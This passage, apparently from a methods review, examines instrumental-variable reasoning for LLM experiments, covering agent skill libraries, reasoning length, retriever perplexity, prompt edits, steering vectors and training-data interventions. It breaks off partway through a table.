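Pairing removed differences between tasks, but it couldn't remove differences in luck between two attempts at the same task. If the agent consulted the library only in attempts that were going to fail, the same useless library would appear to lower the success rate by 50 percentage points. In either case, both arms succeed half the time, so the effect of assignment is zero. The Wald ratio divides that effect by uptake, so it is correctly zero too.

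The bias would disappear if a single random draw decided both runs in a pair, since they would then succeed or fail together. Researchers often try to approximate this by giving both runs the same random seed. But only one of the prompts mentions the library, so the runs can soon diverge, and the shared seed may do little to make their outcomes match. Zhang points out that the size of the bias is then unknown.

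The same problem affects the split in the team experiment. Hsu and colleagues treat the two runs of each task as independent, and note that agents tend to work alone on easy tasks and seek help when stuck. Pairing accounts for tasks that are always hard, but not for a lead agent that finds the answer early on one attempt and gets stuck on another. If such an agent delegates only when stuck, its solo runs will be unusually lucky and will beat the single agent's average on the same tasks. This would produce the pattern in the first row of the table even if the team's instructions had no direct effect. Under Hsu and colleagues' definitions, the coin example has a "complier effect" of 50 points and a direct effect of −50, so a non-zero difference among the other tasks suggests that exclusion may have failed but doesn't prove it.

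Cho and Park (2026), in *Skill Following*, show how much these choices matter. They tested 17 models, mostly older or small ones, on coding and mathematics problems. Each model ran every problem with and without a tool that searches a small library of skills, which are written procedures for particular types of task. In three samples of 80 coding problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did 4 to 16 points better on problems where it retrieved a skill than on problems where it did not. But on the problems where it retrieved a skill, it did 16 to 22 points worse than it did on the same problems without the tool. The two comparisons had opposite signs in 14 of the 39 combinations of model and coding sample that had enough data.

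The paired comparison is the better of the two because it removes the influence of problem difficulty, but it still selects runs by something that happened after assignment. Cho and Park acknowledge this and describe their measure as a signal about a particular set-up rather than an unbiased causal effect.

### Effects without use

Most coding agents now load skills in two stages. The agent's prompt contains the name and a short description of every skill, and the full procedure, or body, enters only if the agent asks for it. In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) describe this arrangement in all four coding scaffolds they plan to test. Every run assigned a skill library therefore gets the descriptions, but only some runs load the bodies. If uptake means loading a body, any influence the descriptions have on their own is a direct effect of assignment.

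Zhang gives an extreme case in which the descriptions improve every attempt and the bodies are useless. Runs that load a body will do better than they would have without the library, so a researcher who looks only at those runs may credit the bodies. The Wald ratio overstates the bodies' effect even more, because its numerator also includes the improvement in runs that loaded nothing.

In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) looked for such effects by running three real agents on 486 office tasks, once without skills and once with each of three skill libraries. One task was to calculate a moving average of a customs-duty rate. The agent correctly answered 37.708% without skills but answered 38.757% with any of the three libraries, although it never opened a skill. Two of the skill descriptions contained the words "revised" and "customs", which Tank and Nama think pushed the agent towards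 a different set of figures.

Descriptions may help more often than they hurt. On spreadsheet tasks, an agent running MiniMax-M2.7 opened a skill on 5% to 14% of tasks, depending on the library. One library still raised the agent's success rate by 6.9 points. The agent solved 62 tasks only with this library, and it opened no skill on 52 of them. Dividing 6.9 points by uptake of 14% would give an estimated effect of 49 points for opening a skill, and dividing by 5% would give 138 points, which is impossible for a success rate.

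Some of these changes are surely noise, because Tank and Nama ran each task only once per condition. Across their comparisons, they counted 553 tasks gained and 324 lost. Zhang explains why we can't tell from such counts how many tasks a library really helps or harms. If an agent has a 50% chance on a task in both conditions, two independent runs will show a gain a quarter of the time and a loss just as often. The customs task is more persuasive than the totals because the agent gave the same wrong answer under three libraries, although Tank and Nama picked it from many tasks after seeing the results.

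Cho and Park's mathematics results contain stronger evidence. In 240 pairs of runs, the model Qwen2.5-7B never received a skill, yet its success rate was 65.8 points lower when the search tool was available. Selection on use can't explain this drop, because the model used no skills. The model might have written malformed search requests, or the service running it might have failed on requests that included a tool, and Cho and Park score such failures as wrong answers. Whatever the cause, assignment changed the score without any uptake, which violates exclusion.

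Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, received a skill in 99 of the 240 runs, and offering it the search tool cut its success rate by 42.1 points. The Wald ratio would be −102 points, but a success rate can't fall by more than 100, so an analyst could tell from the ratio alone that something was wrong. The counts also imply that the success rate fell by 44 points in the 141 runs where Llama received no skill, slightly more than the 39.4-point fall in the runs where it did.

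These models are weak by current standards, and mentioning a search tool in the prompt would probably not lower a newer model's score by 40 points. But when uptake is low, even a direct effect of a point or two can badly distort the estimate.

### A description-only arm

The simplest way to control for the descriptions is to add a third group of runs that sees the same descriptions as the full group but can't load anything. Comparing the full group with this third group removes the effect of the descriptions, and comparing the third group with the group that has no library measures the effect of the descriptions alone. Tank and Nama recommend using these three groups, and Zhang suggests building them into benchmarks.

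In the invented tool example, suppose again that the offer directly adds 2 points to every run. Runs without the tool succeed 50% of the time, and runs with it 56%. Runs that see the tool's description but can't call it would succeed 52% of the time. The difference between the last two groups is 4 points, and 4/0.6 gives the true effect of using the tool, 6.7 points, whereas the original comparison gave 10. The instrument is now whether the tool works, which the laboratory assigns while keeping the description the same in both arms.

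This only works if agents behave alike in the two arms until they try to use the tool. An agent that repeatedly calls a blocked tool wastes time it would have spent on the task, which makes the working tool look better than it is. Telling the agent in advance that the tool is blocked avoids this, but then agents in the two arms read different text.

*MedSkill-E²* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind for medical agents. The agent answered 80 of 87 tasks correctly with complete skills and 44 with only the descriptions visible. Both conditions included the descriptions, so the difference of 41 percentage points must come from the fuller material, which clearly mattered on these tasks. On questions about screening clinical evidence, accuracy was 100% with the complete skills and 15% with only the descriptions. The benefit per use would be larger still if the agent opened the skills on only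 some of the tasks.

We learn little from a description-only arm if the runs given the full skills don't open them either. *Memory-Skill Isomorphism* (2026) compared eight runs given only a skill's description with eight given the full skill. None of the runs opened the skill's body, so the first stage was zero. The success rates differed by 12.5 points, or one run in eight, with an uncertainty of about 45 points either way.

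Lee and colleagues plan a more direct test of whether descriptions matter. In 320 of their 20,400 planned trials, they will check whether making a skill available changes how often an agent takes an action it was not asked to take. They chose their comparisons before collecting the data, which should make the results easier to trust than examples researchers pick out of logs afterwards.

### Equal budgets

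Scaffolds also change how much computation agents can use. Each agent in the team experiment could use 2 million tokens, so a team of three could use 6 million. On average, the single agent used 1.3 to 1.4 million, while most of the teams used 2.9 to 4.2 million. Even a perfect estimate of the effect of forming a team would therefore combine the benefit of collaboration with the benefit of extra computation.

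Forcing uptake doesn't solve this. Hsu and colleagues also built a team in which fixed code, rather than a lead agent, hands out the work, so both coders run on every task. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the team solved 65.5% of tasks and the single agent solved 55.8%. Uptake is 100%, so no instrument is needed. But the team used about 61 million tokens per task, while the single agent used about 12 million. A single agent that made several attempts and chose the best might have done as well.

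Zhang is right that unequal budgets are not always a flaw. A company deciding whether to deploy the team wants to know the effect of the whole package, including the extra computation. But a researcher who wants to explain the improvement needs to separate the effect of the extra computation from that of the rest of the package. The review describes a study by Hajimiri and colleagues in which a plain web agent had 15 steps instead of 10 and a trimmed version of each page. Overall, this agent matched or beat three agents with added memory or skills, often with fewer tokens.

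The researcher should set a token limit before the runs start, with the same total for the whole team as for the single agent. Matching runs afterwards by the tokens they used would bring back the selection problem, because an agent that gets stuck uses more. The limit changes the question slightly, since a team with a tight limit may delegate less, but the comparison then tests the effect of collaboration rather than of extra computation.

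### Randomising the load decision

The most direct remedy is to let the agent work normally until it tries to load a skill or call a tool, and only then randomise whether the request succeeds. In every run that reaches this point, the agent has read the same descriptions and chosen to use the skill. Zhang calls the resulting difference in outcomes the local invocation effect, which is the effect of loading the skill at a moment when the agent would choose to load it, with the descriptions and the remaining budget held fixed.

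In the tool example with a 2-point direct effect, 600 of the 1,000 offered runs call the tool. If the software grants half of these calls at random, the runs with a granted call succeed 66.7% of the time. The runs with a refused call have read the description but can't use the tool, and they succeed 60% of the time. The difference is again 6.7 points, with no division needed. The laboratory now assigns uptake directly, so it needs neither an instrument nor the exclusion restriction. These are also the runs the laboratory cares about, because the agent chose to call the tool.

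In *Not All Skills Help*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomise earlier, when building the skill library. They built 12 versions, including each skill with a probability of 40%, and ran an agent with each version on 15 tasks. Including one rule, about checking that a song is playing on Spotify, lowered the success rate by an average of 6.7 points across those tasks. The full text of every included skill goes into the prompt, so there is no load decision to randomise. The experiment estimates the effect of including a skill, but it can't separate the effect of following the skill from the effect of being distracted by it.

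If an agent's requests to load a skill are refused at random, it still needs a reply, and an error message may lead it to investigate the error. Returning filler text of the same length is an alternative that also separates the effect of a skill's content from the effect of reading a long document. When Cho and Park replaced skills with filler for two of their models, one scored 10 points lower than without the search tool and the other 5 points lower. The real skills were 4 to 14 points worse than filler for one model and up to 4 points better for the other, though most of these differences could be due to chance. Much of the harm may therefore have come from searching and reading rather than from bad advice.

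The laboratory also has to decide what happens after the coin flip. If each request were randomised separately, an agent that kept asking after a refusal would eventually get the skill, so the simplest rule is to randomise the first request and apply the result for the rest of the run. Alternatively, the laboratory can save the agent's state at the moment of the request and continue from it twice, once with the skill and once without. Both continuations have to run live, because a change partway through a run can invalidate the states recorded after that point. Zhang cites an experiment in which Gonuguntla switched models partway through programming tasks, and only 3% of the recorded later states were still valid after the switch.

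Teams of agents are harder to randomise this way. The software could let the lead agent message a coder and then randomly deliver or drop the message. But a lead that waits for a reply that never comes would do worse than one that never sent a message, so the experiment would overstate the benefit of having a coder. An immediate reply saying that no coder is free would reduce this bias, because the lead could return to the task with most of its budget left.

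## Can a randomly assigned prompt or text change serve as an instrument?

An agent either calls a tool or doesn't, and the logs record this. When a laboratory randomises a prompt, uptake is usually harder to measure. It might be how long the model reasons, whether it infers that a patient is a woman, or how strongly a concept is active inside its network. These rarely change alone. For example, a longer response also contains different words, and those words may be what changes the score.

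### Reasoning length

Developers want to know how much accuracy a model gains from another thousand tokens of reasoning, because tokens cost money. Comparing long and short responses in the logs doesn't measure this reliably, since models write more when they are stuck. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) reports that across ten reasoning models, shorter reasoning was associated with higher accuracy, even among attempts at the same question. Removing failed approaches from the reasoning text raised accuracy substantially, so length was partly a sign of earlier mistakes.

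Randomly assigning an instruction to think longer avoids this selection. But the instruction is part of the model's input, as skill descriptions are part of an agent's, so it may also lead the model to use another method, change the format or check its work more carefully. Any of these could change accuracy even if the extra length had no effect.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, raise this objection to length experiments that rely on prompts, and they avoided such prompts in their main test. They sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same mathematics questions and paired short responses with responses from the same model that were at least 1.5 times as long. They kept only pairs that a judge model considered to follow the same plan. In ordinary samples from one small Qwen3 model, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25. In same-plan pairs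 from 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer response was only 0.5 percentage points less accurate, with a 95% interval from 1.0 points less to zero.

Length still helped in a few cases. Longer responses were 1.9 points more accurate in the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and 7.9 points more accurate on grade-school problems in an older Mistral model. Wang and Reid had other models label the extra text without seeing which response was correct. Checking was more common in pairs where the longer response was the correct one, but restating and elaborating were not.

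This doesn't show that longer thinking is useless. A model told to think longer may benefit by abandoning a bad plan, and comparing pairs of responses with the same plan excludes that benefit. Wang and Reid also didn't randomise which response was long. But the result about checking is a serious problem for the instrument, because one instruction might add 500 tokens of checking and another 500 tokens of restatement. The first stages would be identical, but the Wald ratios would differ, and neither ratio would predict the effect of a third instruction.

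An experimenter can also set length directly. Wang and Reid padded short solutions with fluent text that contained no reasoning, then asked six models to answer from them. Padding changed accuracy by between -2.5 and +4.9 points, while real reasoning of similar length beat the padding by 2 to 25 points. The weakness of this test is that models would not write such text. In a pilot that tested whether the model would have produced each of 335 long rewrites of solutions, every rewrite failed at its first token.

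*An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) describes another direct approach, which raises the limit on reasoning steps for attempts that failed and lowers it for attempts that succeeded. Grouping attempts by outcome also groups them by luck, as looking only at runs that used a tool can do. A model with a 30% chance of solving each task would, on a second try, solve about 30% of the tasks it had failed, even with the limit unchanged. Rerunning a random half of the failures under the old limit would show how many of the new successes come from the second try rather than the higher limit.

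### The first word of the reasoning

A single word is a much smaller intervention than an instruction. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) made three small reasoning models begin their reasoning with "Okay" or "Alright", which usually precede long reasoning, or with "To" or "First", which usually precede short reasoning. The forced word changed the length in the expected direction. It doesn't appear to contain any information about how to solve the problem, so it looks like a promising instrument for reasoning length.

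They also swapped the first word of partly completed reasoning, kept the next 49 to 199 tokens unchanged and let the model continue. The table gives their results on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with 49 tokens kept. The last column is the change in accuracy divided by the change in length, which uses the first word as an instrument. Liu and colleagues didn't use it that way.

| Model | New first word | Remaining tokens | Accuracy | Wald ratio, points per 1,000 tokens |
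|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | To | 3,503 → 1,368 | 78.0% → 73.5% | 2.1 |
| Qwen-1.5B | Okay | 354 → 2,806 | 66.5% → 77.6% | 4.5 |
| Qwen-7B | To | 2,960 → 2,133 | 88.3% → 88.4% | −0.1 |
| Qwen-7B | Okay | 333 → 1,786 | 75.8% → 86.4% | 7.3 |
| Llama-8B | To | 3,253 → 2,236 | 81.7% → 79.3% | 2.4 |
| Llama-8B | Okay | 337 → 2,272 | 58.6% → 78.1% | 10.1 |

The ratio is several times larger when the new word lengthens the reasoning than when it shortens it. That alone doesn't refute exclusion. When uptake is a number of tokens, the Wald ratio is a weighted average of the gain per token:

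Wald ratio = E[βᵢ × (Dᵢ(1) − Dᵢ(0))] / E[Dᵢ(1) − Dᵢ(0)].

Here βᵢ is the average gain per token on question i over the range of reasoning lengths that the word shifts. For Llama-8B, "Okay" raises the average length from about 340 tokens to 2,270, and "To" lowers it from 3,250 to 2,240. An extra 1,000 tokens could easily help more when added to 300 than to 2,200. Liu and colleagues also stopped the reasoning at about 8,200 tokens and marked unfinished answers wrong, so shorter reasoning was more likely to finish within the limit.

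The ratio also depends on the mix of questions. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), accuracy varied with length mainly on questions that the model solved some of the time. Accuracy stayed high on easy questions and low on the hardest ones at almost any length. A ratio from one benchmark may therefore be wrong for another, even for the same model.

The ratio of accuracy change to length change is meaningless when the word barely changes the length. On grade-school problems with 199 tokens kept, "Okay" added 32 tokens to Qwen-7B's remaining reasoning and "Alright" added 19. Accuracy changed by less than half a point in either case, but the ratio is +6 points per 1,000 tokens for "Okay" and −21 for "Alright".

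The more serious objection is that the word affects how the model reasons. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) distinguish linear reasoning, where the model goes straight to an answer, from backtracking, where it rechecks and revises its steps. They connect the first token to the choice between these styles, which differ in accuracy as well as length. "Okay" therefore probably leads to more checking, and the ratio includes the benefit of that checking in the estimated effect of length.

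Liu and colleagues' other results make it hard to separate the opening word's effect on the length of the reasoning from its effect on the content. The word still changed the remaining length when the next 199 tokens were the same. Blocking attention to the word at the later positions most sensitive to it reduced the difference in length between "First" and "Okay" by 51% to 96%. So the word still influences which tokens the model chooses well into the reasoning, and those choices determine what the reasoning contains as well as when it stops. "Alright" gives almost the same ratios as "Okay" on the competition problems, but this is little reassurance if both words start the same style of reasoning.

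The first word is therefore a poor instrument for length, and the same is probably true of any wording that makes a model think for longer.

### Document source as an instrument for perplexity

In *Perplexity-Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) explicitly used an instrument to study retrievers, the models that score how relevant a document is to a search query. Many retrievers score a document higher after a language model has rewritten it, even when its meaning seems unchanged. Wang and colleagues suspected the cause was perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Machine-written text usually has lower perplexity than human-written text.

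A simple comparison of perplexity and relevance scores would mix up perplexity with subject matter, since research papers are harder to predict than casual conversation. Wang and colleagues therefore used the document's source as the instrument. Z is 1 for a version rewritten by Llama 2 and 0 for the human original, D is perplexity and Y is the retriever's score. Leaving out constants, the two stages are

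D = β₁Z + residual,

Y = β₂D̂ + residual, where D̂ = β̂₁Z.

The first stage predicts perplexity from source alone, and the second relates the score to that prediction. Because Z takes only two values, β̂₂ is the Wald ratio. The estimated first-stage coefficient was between −0.38 and −0.44, depending on the dataset and the randomness of the rewriting. The next table gives the estimates of β₂, with an asterisk where p is below 0.05.

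| Retriever | DL19 (general) | TREC-COVID (biomedical) | SCIDOCS (scientific papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −9.32* | −1.69* | −2.44 |
| RoBERTa | −28.15* | +2.42 | −6.42* |
| ANCE | −0.52* | +0.09 | −0.23 |
| TAS-B | −0.96* | −0.48* | −0.39 |
| Contriever | −0.02 | −0.05* | −0.02 |
| coCondenser | −0.69* | −0.32* | −0.26 |

Sixteen of the 18 estimates are negative and ten are significant, so lower perplexity appears to raise relevance scores. This interpretation requires that a document's source affects its score only through perplexity, as Wang and colleagues assert. But a language model that rewrites a document may also tidy its structure, replace rare words with common ones, drop details or state the topic earlier, and a retriever could respond to any of these changes. Wang and colleagues say that rewritten documents may be more coherent, and that they did not consider changes in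 meaning enough.

Human annotators compared 360 pairs of documents and judged the two versions equally relevant in all but four. This is good evidence that rewriting rarely changed relevance for a human reader, but weak evidence for exclusion, because a retriever can respond to features that people ignore. Perplexity is supposed to be one of them. Pairing each original with its own rewrite secures independence but not exclusion.

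Wang and colleagues repeated the estimate with rewrites made at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the language model chooses words. The estimates changed by less than 20%. However, the first stage also barely changed, so a direct effect of rewriting that was similar in size at each temperature would have left the bias γ/π about the same. Comparing low- and high-temperature rewrites is more informative, since a machine wrote both. When Wang and colleagues did this, average scores fell as temperature and perplexity rose, with correlations stronger than −0.8. A higher temperature also changes which words appear, but this comparison removes the differences from human writing that all the rewrites share.

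They also used the estimate to correct the retrievers, by subtracting β̂₂ × D from each score. This reduced or reversed the preference for machine-written text, and they took its success as support for their explanation. But the correction would work on average whatever the cause. If ΔY and ΔD are the average differences between the two sources, then β̂₂ = ΔY/ΔD, and the corrected difference is

ΔY − (ΔY/ΔD) × ΔD = 0.

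This is exactly true only in the data that produced the estimate. On new data the correction was often wrong. On the scientific papers, for example, it moved BERT from a slight preference for machine-written text to a strong preference for human text. Wang and colleagues' theoretical evidence is better. They prove that in a simplified retriever, training for retrieval and training for text prediction push the model in related directions, which makes some effect of perplexity plausible. But the instrument can't show how much of the preference perplexity explains.

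### One edit, several perceptions

Many experiments change only a word or two in a prompt. An auditor might swap a patient's gender in a medical question and count how often the diagnosis changes. The edited word is the assignment, and uptake is the gender the model attributes to the patient.

Editing a prompt to change an attribute such as gender also changes its wording, so in *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) call every such edit a compound treatment. Swapping gender in 919 medical questions changed DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9% of the time, but paraphrasing a single sentence changed it 14.1%. They recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that alters a similar share of the tokens. When they reanalysed an earlier study of two Llama models this way, only 5 of 120 tests found a larger response to the edit than to the paraphrase, and none of the five involved gender.

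These counts of changed answers exaggerate the problem for an instrument. If an edit makes some answers right and as many others wrong, the changes cancel in the average score, so γ is zero and the edit only adds noise. Wording causes bias when it shifts scores consistently in one direction, as it might if every prompt in one arm contains the same extra sentence. Averages can also reveal effects that counts miss. When Yang and colleagues changed biographies from male to female, the log-odds that a Qwen model assigned to "professor" over "nurse" fell by about 0.5, a clear effect, but the share of changed answers was only 0.7 percentage points higher than with a paraphrase.

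A paraphrase also can't control for other attributes that the edit conveys. A different name may change the race, age and income that a reader infers, while a paraphrase leaves all of them alone. In some evaluations an edit may even affect whether the model recognises a test. Suppose that an edit changes perceived race in a share π₁ of cases and perceived income in a share π₂, and that these perceptions have constant effects β₁ and β₂. Dividing by the first stage for race gives

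(β₁π₁ + β₂π₂) / π₁ = β₁ + β₂π₂/π₁.

The second term is γ/π again, with income as the direct route. In an invented example, a pair of names changes perceived race in 80% of cases and perceived income in 40%. The change in perceived race shifts the outcome by 2 points, and the change in perceived income shifts it by 5. The effect of assignment is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.6 points. Dividing by 0.8 gives an estimated race effect of 4.5 points, more than double the true figure.

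A second pair of names can help separate the effects if it changes the perceptions in different proportions. Suppose the second pair also changes perceived race in 80% of cases but perceived income in only 10%, and the effect of assignment is 2.1 points. That effect is 1.5 points smaller than the first pair's, and the share of cases in which perceived income changes is 30 percentage points lower. The effect of perceived income is therefore 1.5 / 0.3 = 5 points, and the effect of perceived race is (2.1 − 0.1 × 5) / 0.8 = 2 points. This works only if the researcher has measured every perception that matters, and asking a model what it perceives may change its answer.

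Separating the perceptions is not always the right aim. *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) examines experiments in which people, rather than models, respond to racial cues. When uptake is a perception, the cue determines which other perceptions change with it, so the researcher can't choose which effect the experiment estimates. Leavitt argues that the combined effect may still be the one of interest, because people's ideas of a racial group often include associated traits. In a reanalysis of a campaign experiment that treated race as a feature of the candidate, Hispanic voters preferred Hispanic candidates when associated traits varied with ethnicity, but not when everything else was equal. An auditor of a hiring model should also choose between the combined effect and the effect of one perception before defining uptake.

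Conversations add a further difficulty, because uptake depends partly on the user. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot randomly instructed to be rude. A therapist calms the exchange while an internet troll escalates it, so how rude the conversation becomes depends on who is talking. Using the random instruction as an instrument could deal with this selection, but only if the instruction affects users' attitudes solely through rudeness. That condition may fail, because a chatbot told to be rude may also explain less or end the conversation sooner.

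### Steering vectors

Steering changes the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers pass on as it processes text, instead of the wording. A common method runs the model on pairs of contrasting examples, such as one answer that agrees with a user's mistake and one that corrects it. The average difference in activations is called a steering vector, and the experimenter adds it to the activations while the model is answering. The experimenter controls the vector completely, but it may change other concepts besides the intended one. The vector is therefore still an assignment, and the strength of the intended concept is the uptake.

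In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) set the strength of the steering and separately measure how strongly the concept appears as the model writes. But they measure this by the similarity between the model's activations and the direction they added, so some of the measured increase probably comes from the addition itself. They acknowledge that steering is rarely "surgical" and try to adjust for other changes in the text using embeddings, which are numerical summaries of its content. A detailed embedding also reveals whether the text was steered, which leaves no comparable unsteered texts, so they first remove the information about the intended concept from the embedding. This reduced the error in simulations with known effects, but it can't adjust for changes that the embedding doesn't capture.

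Researchers usually check a steering vector by comparing it with random directions of the same size. If the real vector has a larger effect, they often conclude that the effect is specific to the intended concept. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested this reasoning with a vector meant to stop the model Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistakes. Every direction was scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount. The real vector shifted the model's preference between a correct and a sycophantic answer by 4.23 units. The 320 random directions shifted it by 1.12 units on average, 26.5% as much, and none had as large an effect as the real vector.

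So roughly a quarter of the effect needs no particular direction, which resembles the effect of a paraphrase. The rest depends on direction, but the random-direction test can't identify the concept responsible. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the real vector, so the test only rules out unrelated directions. Luo and colleagues found that, among the directions they tried, those with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the real vector produced 73% of its effect, so many different directions would pass the test.

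A stricter control rebuilds the vector after randomly swapping the two sides of some example pairs, which is meant to scramble the concept and keep everything else. Four of 320 such vectors had a larger effect than the real one, so the real vector failed the threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. But a quarter of the scrambled vectors still had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector, and the four with larger effects were all above 0.8. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence that the real vector is unspecific, since some of the controls contained much of the same direction.

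Luo and colleagues' most useful test checked whether a steering vector makes a model more truthful or just more likely to contradict the user. Either kind of vector should help when the user is wrong, but only the second should hurt when the user is right. They tested both cases on 64 facts, with two models and two scoring methods. Steering raised the score in all four combinations when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of them when the user was right. When people rated freely written answers instead, steering helped DeepSeek-V2-Lite when the user was wrong and did no harm when the user was right, while Qwen showed no clear improvement when the user was wrong. If the experiment had included only mistaken users, any gains from contradicting them would have been attributed to truthfulness.

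## Can randomly assigned training data serve as an instrument?

A laboratory that randomises training data needs an instrument only if it wants to know how a skill the model learns from the data affects another behaviour, as in the example of the forty small models. If it has already run dozens of data experiments, it can pool them, using each as a separate instrument for the same skill.

### The effect of the data itself

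In *CAUSALMIX*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of a training mixture as a causal problem but don't use an instrument. They did 512 training runs with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. For each run they drew a pool of candidate data and measured its difficulty, complexity and writing style. They then drew random proportions of five kinds of data (coding, instruction following, mathematics, knowledge and safety), trained the model on 100,000 examples in those proportions and tested it on benchmarks.

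Every run trains on exactly the mixture it was assigned, so assignment and treatment are the same and there is no exclusion restriction to satisfy. Tang and colleagues instead assume that a run's score is the one its mixture would produce under the fixed training recipe (consistency) and that the mixture is unrelated to the run's potential scores once the pool is known (ignorability). They also assume that the 512 runs include mixtures similar to those of interest and that scores change smoothly between mixtures. Drawing the mixtures at random secures ignorability. Tang and colleagues accept that their estimates would need a weaker interpretation if someone had chosen the mixtures after seeing earlier results.

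They approximate the expected score for a pool with characteristics x as

E[Y | x, T] ≈ g(x) + θ₁(x) log T₁ + … + θ₅(x) log T₅,

where Tₖ is the share of data of kind k and g(x) is a baseline for the pool. Each θ includes every route from the data to the score. Because the shares add up to 100%, more of one kind of data also means less of another.

Tang and colleagues found that knowledge data lowered scores when the data was difficult, and they interpret this as a conflict between factual knowledge and reasoning. Their estimates can't establish this because they didn't measure either skill as an intermediate step, and the knowledge data may instead have displaced more useful examples. The estimates also depend on which benchmarks are used to measure performance. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture chosen by one version of their method averaged 62.3 on the benchmarks used to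 choose the mixture, compared with 60.0 for a model trained on an equal mixture. On other benchmarks, it averaged 48.0, compared with 49.6 for the equal mixture.

### Using data to change an internal skill

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) come closer to using data as an instrument in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, although they don't describe their work that way. They study induction heads, a type of attention head. Attention heads are parts of a language model that bring in information from earlier text, and induction heads use that information to continue repeated patterns, such as predicting "B" after "A B … A". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) argues that these heads play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to do better on later text.

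Chen and colleagues trained four models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They estimated how strongly each training sample pushed a chosen attention head towards copying, during the period when such heads form. In the smallest model, they scored 1,024,000 samples and selected the top 100,000. Many of the highest-ranked samples were repetitive XML, LaTeX or meaningless strings. They then retrained the model, either duplicating the selected samples or preventing it from learning from them. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of random samples.

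Duplicating the influential samples made the heads form sooner, and excluding them delayed or weakened the heads. Doing the same with random samples made little difference. In a related test, Chen and colleagues added artificial samples that imitated the influential ones. This raised the induction score by 10% to 16%, and in the smallest model it rose from 0.432 to 0.485. The score measures how strongly a head attends to the token it should copy.

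In-context learning improved when the induction heads strengthened and got worse when they weakened. Chen and colleagues measured in-context learning as the model's prediction error on the 500th token of a text minus its average error on the first 50. They call the result "direct causal evidence" that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but accept that hidden confounders remain possible. They plot the two changes side by side but don't estimate a Wald ratio, which would measure how much in-context learning improves for a given rise in the induction score.

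If we treat this experiment as an instrument, the assignment (Z) is the choice between influential and random samples, uptake (D) is the induction score, and the score (Y) measures in-context learning. Exclusion then requires that the influential samples improve in-context learning only by strengthening the induction head. The random samples control for the effects of extra data in general, but not for other effects of repetitive text, which could also train other parts of the network to use distant context. A general improvement in the model is a less likely explanation, because extra influential data barely changed language modelling or factual recall in the three models that Chen and colleagues checked.

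Measuring uptake by the score of a single induction head creates another problem, because the data can also affect in-context learning through other heads. Samples that strengthen one head tend to strengthen others too, and in the largest model some heads weakened while others grew stronger. The model's overall ability to copy would be a better measure of uptake.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) instead suppressed copying in a 1-billion-parameter model. Training ignored the model's errors on the 31.7% of tokens that an induction head could predict, so it did little to reward copying. At the end of training, the model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than that of a normally trained model. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect. After 5,000 steps, accuracy was 93.7% with normal training, 93.5% with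 random tokens ignored and 13.3% with copyable tokens ignored.

If in-context learning in general depended on copying, this model should have struggled to infer a rule from examples, such as matching countries to their capitals. Across 34 tasks of this kind it averaged 19.5%, close to the normal model's 20.6%. When the examples never contained the correct answer, it scored 22.1%, against the normal model's 15.1%. A Wald ratio based on the last two figures would imply that copying harms in-context learning. Exclusion is doubtful here too, though, because the training may have taught the model to avoid repetition, which helps when repeating an answer from the examples is always wrong.

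Şahin and colleagues also examined a measure of in-context learning nearly identical to Chen and colleagues', and found that it mainly reflects copying. At positions in the text where copying could not help, the normal model showed no sudden improvement and did about as well as the model with suppressed copying. Chen and colleagues' score may therefore be largely a second measurement of uptake. Their experiment is good evidence that repetitive data speeds up copying, but weak evidence about other kinds of in-context learning.

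An experimenter can switch off an attention head in a trained model directly, without an instrument. In the small models tested in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the strongest induction head significantly reduced copying in three cases. Removing the block of ordinary neurons in the same layer had a similar or larger effect, so copying doesn't depend on the head alone. Such tests show whether the trained model relies on a head, but not whether the head had to form before the model could learn something else. Answering that question still requires intervening during training.

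### Pooling many data experiments

A single data experiment gives one Wald ratio. Peysakhovich and Eckles (2017), in *Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables*, show how to combine many experiments. They were thinking of internet companies, which run hundreds of randomised tests on their users. For example, a video service might want to know how watching funny videos affects subscriptions, and may already have run many tests that changed what people watched.

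The standard method is two-stage least squares, the two-step regression used in the perplexity study. With many experiments, the first stage gives the average uptake in each assigned group, and the second stage regresses the score on those averages. When the groups are the same size, this is equivalent to fitting a straight line to a plot of each group's average score against its average uptake. The slope is the estimated effect of uptake.

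In this invented example, a laboratory trains many models on each of four datasets and many more on none of them. The datasets differ in how much they increase the share of models that check their steps. Checking adds 20 points to a model's score, so each percentage point increase in that share adds 0.2 points to the group's average. The last three columns show how the average score would change under different assumptions about the datasets' direct effects.

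| Added data | Increase in share of models that check | No direct effects | Direct effects unrelated to uptake | Direct effects that grow with uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Textbook solutions | 10 | +2 | +3 | +3 |
| Marked homework | 20 | +4 | +3 | +6 |
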